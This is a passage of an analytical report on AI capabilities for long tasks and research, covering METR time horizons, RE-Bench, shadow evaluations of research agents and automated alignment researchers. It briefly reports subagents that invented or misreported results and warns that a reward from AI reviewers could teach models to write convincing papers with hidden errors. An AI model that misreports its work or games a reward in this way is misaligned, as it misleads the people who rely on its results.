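The first participant replied that people who do research well have usually done a few projects of similar length before. The participant recalled that college students in philosophy classes had only ever written short essays and had trouble with serious long ones. People need to do only a few long projects to learn how, but the participant took this as a sign that people learn everything from few examples, not just how to do long projects.

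By the end, the two participants agreed that a person needs very little practice and disagreed only about whether any is necessary. The example of the philosophy students doesn't settle the question, because they were also new to serious reading in the subject, which might explain a poor first essay. A student also gets practice during her first long project. She can learn in the tenth month from what went wrong in the second, and she retains what she learns. The second participant thought that a model could also try to learn on the job, but that models learn too little from each example for this to work.

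Someone else suggested that evolution had already given people the practice, as an instinctive grasp of long-term goals, and that pretraining text contained too few records of long projects for a model to acquire the same thing. A more optimistic participant pointed out that reinforcement learning on short tasks rewards splitting up problems and checking one's work, habits that matter more as tasks get longer. The per-step formula supports this, since raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% lifts success on a five-step task from 77% to 95%, and on a fifty-step task from 8% to 61%.

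Nobody in the exchange offered experimental evidence. The h1 results come closest, and they support training on longer chains, though those chains were far shorter than the tasks the participants had in mind.

### From one hour to sixteen

METR's measurements show how quickly the results on long tasks have changed. METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors timed people with relevant expertise on three collections of mostly software tasks, then ran the models on the same tasks. They fitted a curve that can be written as

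P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives 0.5. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works for 16 hours, and the model may finish in a fraction of that time.

In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the figures in January with Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a larger set of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon became 60 minutes, GPT-5's was 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes. By May, METR had listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page for new results. METR considers measurements above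 16 hours unreliable with those tasks, so the figure is a lower bound.

By the per-step formula, a small change in per-step accuracy could account for this whole range. If each minute of human work counts as one step, a horizon of 60 minutes implies an error rate of 1.15% per minute, and a horizon of 16 hours implies 0.07%. On a test of one-minute tasks, the success rate would rise from 98.9% to 99.9%.

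### How firm the figures are

Time horizon estimates depend heavily on which tasks METR uses. The change to Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. In March METR made a further correction that cut some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so few were long enough to measure the newest models.

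The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 16-hour horizon could be 7 or 37 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, their times would understate how long those tasks are, which could affect the doubling time as well.

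The same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts some doubt on the early part of the trend, but the rise from 60 minutes to 16 hours lies above the flat range.

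The per-step formula predicts that a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's published 80% figures are a poor test of this. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't follow the top and bottom of the data separately. A model that improves on tasks it rarely completes can even end up with a lower 80% horizon.

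METR updated its tests again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where judgement mattered. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

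These results favour the first of the five reasons, the one about judgement. They also suggest that judgement and length are separate problems. A person may need only a few minutes to score an argument, so a model's weakness at scoring can't come from too many steps, and practice on longer tasks might not fix it.

### What the rise can show

Models now complete software tasks far longer than most of the paid tasks described in public. This does not show that short training tasks are enough, because the developers of the leading models do not disclose how long their training tasks are, and the increase in task length could have several causes.

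Training on short tasks may have made each step more reliable, as the formula suggests. Developers may also have trained models on many more long tasks without long human demonstrations, by letting them practise in RL environments or on chains of real software changes. Better harnesses may account for part of the improvement. METR's measurements don't show how much each factor contributed, because they record only whether a finished system succeeded.

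*How to game the METR plot* argues that developers may also have bought tasks like the ones METR uses. It counts only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, most of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs. OpenAI has said publicly that it targets these skills in its Codex coding models, and data companies such as Scale AI and Mercor can supply more tasks of this kind. Getting one or two of the 14 right would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Developers have commercial reasons to want these skills, so they may not have intended to improve the score, and METR has since enlarged its set of tasks. But a longer horizon may partly reflect purchases in a narrow field.

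The timing of the acceleration is weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than they do. Similarly, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the acceleration is a one-time gain that brings the older trend forward by less than a year. If they are right, the amount of practice mattered a great deal, but neither shows how long the practice tasks were.

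A horizon measured on software is also weak evidence about horizons on other work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of chess, where a similar analysis would have assigned early-1990s programs horizons of hours or days. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than the METR trend implies.

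The rise rules out the claim that models built mainly from existing text and refined with paid data of the present kind cannot do software work that takes a person many hours. A developer could test whether short training tasks alone would have been enough by training one copy of a model on tasks of up to an hour and another on tasks of up to sixteen hours, with equal computing for both, and comparing their horizons. In h1's small-scale version of this comparison, the copy trained only on single problems barely improved on chains of problems.

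## Research projects lasting hours to weeks

The case for a ceiling looks strongest in research, because published papers seldom record why the researchers chose their question, which approaches they gave up, or how they narrowed a claim after an experiment went badly. Keystroke logs of students writing papers capture only a little of this.

### RE-Bench and the value of more time

In 2024 METR released RE-Bench, which compares people with AI agents on the same machine-learning research problems. In a paper of the same name, Wijk, Lin and colleagues describe its seven environments, each of which has a starting program and a score to improve. One task is to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it produces. Another is to work out the best settings for a large training run from the results of small ones. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

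With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents write and run code quickly, so they could have a result while a person was still reading the instructions. People gained more from extra time, roughly as one would expect if the agents had practised only on short tasks.

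The 32-hour budget covered several separate attempts, of which only the best counted. The experts' budget was made up of four eight-hour attempts, so nobody worked on one problem for 32 hours.

Agents have since caught up on these problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's published run logs, gives success rates of 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures count each run as a success or a failure, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores, and developers may have trained their models on similar problems. Still, RE-Bench now gives little support to the claim that agents stop improving after a few hours.

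RE-Bench also removes much of what makes research difficult. Its designers chose the questions, and a score usually shows whether an idea has worked.

### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent research questions but no score. The questions came from researchers who had submitted two papers to the NeurIPS conference. Those papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. It worked on each question for six days and wrote a paper, which the researchers who had supplied the question graded as they would a conference submission. These graders had spent months on the same problem. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

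The first question was whether a developer can control a chat model's personality by changing its weights, treating traits such as cheerfulness as separate directions. The second was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. A hospital might need such a warning if its mix of patients changes, because it may not learn for months which predictions were wrong.

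Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in the open-source harness OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for model use and further credits for processors, and it could search the web, start subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced literature reviews that impressed the graders. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it could not fix.

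The graders rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both runs went wrong early. The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. The detector agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial datasets. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but objected to its concluding from a few failed signals that none could succeed. In the review, Nguyen called this a "proof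 by example" fallacy.

A subagent reviewed each draft, seeing only the document itself, and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised several objections that the human graders later made, including that the personality traits looked "hand-picked". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents did report their negative results honestly, and they caught five cases where a subagent had invented or misreported something.

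Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. The new agent did find a dataset with a real change in it, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. Both Opus agents had finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, but GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

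Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The study's core team is also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. But besides the grades, the team had evidence from the agents' logs, which it spent over a hundred hours studying, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team.

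### Which faults longer demonstrations might correct

The table combines faults from the two reviews with faults that Kirgis and colleagues found in the logs. Nobody retrained the agents on longer examples, so the last column is a judgement about what such examples could teach.

| Fault | Would longer demonstrations help? |
|---|---|
| Dropped ambitious ideas after one small test | Plausibly, if they show someone repeating a failed test on more data |
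| Never abandoned a weak project and started again | Plausibly, since finished papers almost never include this |
| Met serious criticism with caveats | Plausibly, if they include the criticism and the redesigned experiment |
| Chose traits and datasets without a good reason | Perhaps, if they include the choices a researcher rejected |
| Left budgets unused or spent them too fast | Perhaps, but people work at a different pace |
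| Treated a few failures as proof of impossibility | Probably not, because the error is visible on a single page |
| Used a measure that may have been circular | Probably not, because a reader can spot it in minutes |
| Wrote dense prose full of irrelevant detail | Probably not, because clear papers are already plentiful |
| Offered little beyond existing methods | Doubtful, because a record of one discovery may not teach anyone to make another |
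| Exceeded the nine-page limit | No, because the agent had the rule and a program could enforce it |

Some of these faults have little to do with the length of the project. A labeller could explain the circular measure, for example, in a five-minute task. The personality agent fine-tuned a model on text typical of a trait, then measured success partly by counting words typical of that trait. A model that had learned only to use cheerful words would therefore score well on cheerfulness.

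Changing course is a better candidate. Suppose a researcher tests a warning signal on three small tables and finds nothing. She suspects that three tables are too few, spends two days collecting thirty, and finds that the signal works only on large ones. She then rewrites her question to be about large tables, and her paper will probably open as if she had always meant to study them. A record of the whole week would show why the first failure deserved a second look and how she changed the question without giving up on it.

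Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they have learned from human data but work much faster than people. An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, yet it may treat that as barely enough time for one revision. For teaching pacing, records of well-managed agent runs might be better examples than recordings of people, which would repeat the unsuitable pace.

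### The research intern

The developers' own measurements are more favourable, though they mostly concern narrower tasks. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People choose the question under this definition, and they also still judge which results are worth pursuing.

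All the figures in the announcement are the company's own. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This ratio measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. Agents were writing more code, monitoring more experiments and answering more technical questions than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

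In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a small clarification or the idea that rescued the project, and the figure doesn't separate the two. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended research probably produces more uncertain outcomes, so the success rates may describe work with more clear-cut results.

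These interventions could be useful training data, like the corrections ByteDance's annotators made to UI-TARS-2, and nobody has to pay a contractor to stage them. For example, a log might show a researcher stopping an agent in its third hour and telling it to try a larger dataset, which is close to what the shadow evaluations suggest is missing.

### Automated researchers with a score to climb

In Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and invented facts. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent proposed a training method and trained the target model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others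 to read.

The score rewarded improvement on several tests at once. For each test, the researchers calculated

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

so a model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean across three to five tests. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is a third, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the rest.

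The best methods reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each person submitted a written idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. RE-Bench had found that human researchers are good at improving their work over several hours, but the researchers here had no chance to do so.

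In a second comparison, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea, which the agents could abandon after a fair try, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's choice of starting point had no measurable benefit for this kind of problem.

The agents mostly used known techniques. On flattery, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own corrected answers, an approach that already dominated the literature. Known techniques were enough because the aim was to raise a score rather than to discover something new. These are again a developer's own results, and they cover only failures that existing tests or automated audits can measure. The researchers expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, since each trial would also take days.

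### Why open questions remain harder

Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at research in Anthropic's study but failed in the main shadow evaluations, even though any gaps in its training data on human research were the same in both. This favours the explanation that open-ended research is hard because its results are hard to score. Anthropic's agents learned within an hour or so whether an idea had worked, while the detector agent had to judge for itself whether a failed test meant anything. However, Anthropic's questions were also narrower and its agents got many more attempts, which may explain some of the difference.

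A reliable AI reviewer of research papers could also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations mostly rejected the drafts, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. One of the outside review tools also recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some alignment research tasks are so hard to supervise that neither people nor agents may notice a systematic error. A reward based on their judgements could teach a model to write convincing papers with undetected mistakes.

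However, research tasks can be hard for models even when the answers are checkable. In the science edition of Terminal-Bench, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 30.0% of attempts at 70 tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the 129 research problems in its *GeneBench Pro*. These results are compatible with the scoring explanation, because only the grader can see the answer key and the agent gets no feedback from it while working. But *GeneBench Pro* also describes "a consistent gap between noticing and acting", which resembles the personality agent's response to its reviewers. GPT-5.5 had passed only 12.0% of the same problems, so whatever limits models on this benchmark is diminishing quickly.

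Weak memory explains some of the faults. The agents in the shadow evaluations acknowledged their instructions at the start but later ignored them, probably because they lost track of them as the record of their work grew. But the decisions that did the most damage came in the first five to 14 hours, when there was less to forget. The harness bug also wiped the detector agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's only five, yet their papers did not clearly differ in quality. Anthropic's agents managed with very little memory. They began each round in a fresh session and read a file listing what they had tried and how it had scored. A project is easier to resume when its history fits in such a list than when the agent has to remember why it came to distrust an early result.

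Poor judgement fits the evidence better than poor memory does, and it doesn't only appear in long projects. When Kirgis and colleagues asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness after some pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example. They also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and could keep notes on what they had learned, but did not improve. Losing the notes can't explain that result, so the models must have had trouble drawing useful lessons or acting on them.

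The shortage of recorded projects might explain the poor judgement. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The agents were therefore good at the parts of research that papers describe, such as background, hypotheses and procedures, but soon afterwards went wrong on the parts that papers leave out. For example, Nguyen knew that certain signals fail, but people seldom publish lists of things that didn't work.

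Other evidence complicates this account. In an experiment described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 936 agents chose their own hypotheses within broad themes and each wrote a study. In a blind comparison with human papers, their work scored higher for rigour and lower for novelty. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human ones. However, Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Published papers rarely show such corrections, so models have evidently learned to make them despite having few examples. The agents did much worse at finding a question worth asking, which is just as poorly recorded.

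These studies show a real weakness, but none of them varied the training data, so the claim that short tasks limit research ability is still a guess. Scoring is the better-supported explanation, given the difference between Opus 4.8's two performances. Even if missing examples are to blame for the poor judgement, fixing it might not take long demonstrations. The detector agent needed to check, after a failed test, whether it had used enough data. An experienced researcher could demonstrate that in ten minutes, and a developer could buy thousands of such demonstrations, each with a different failed test.
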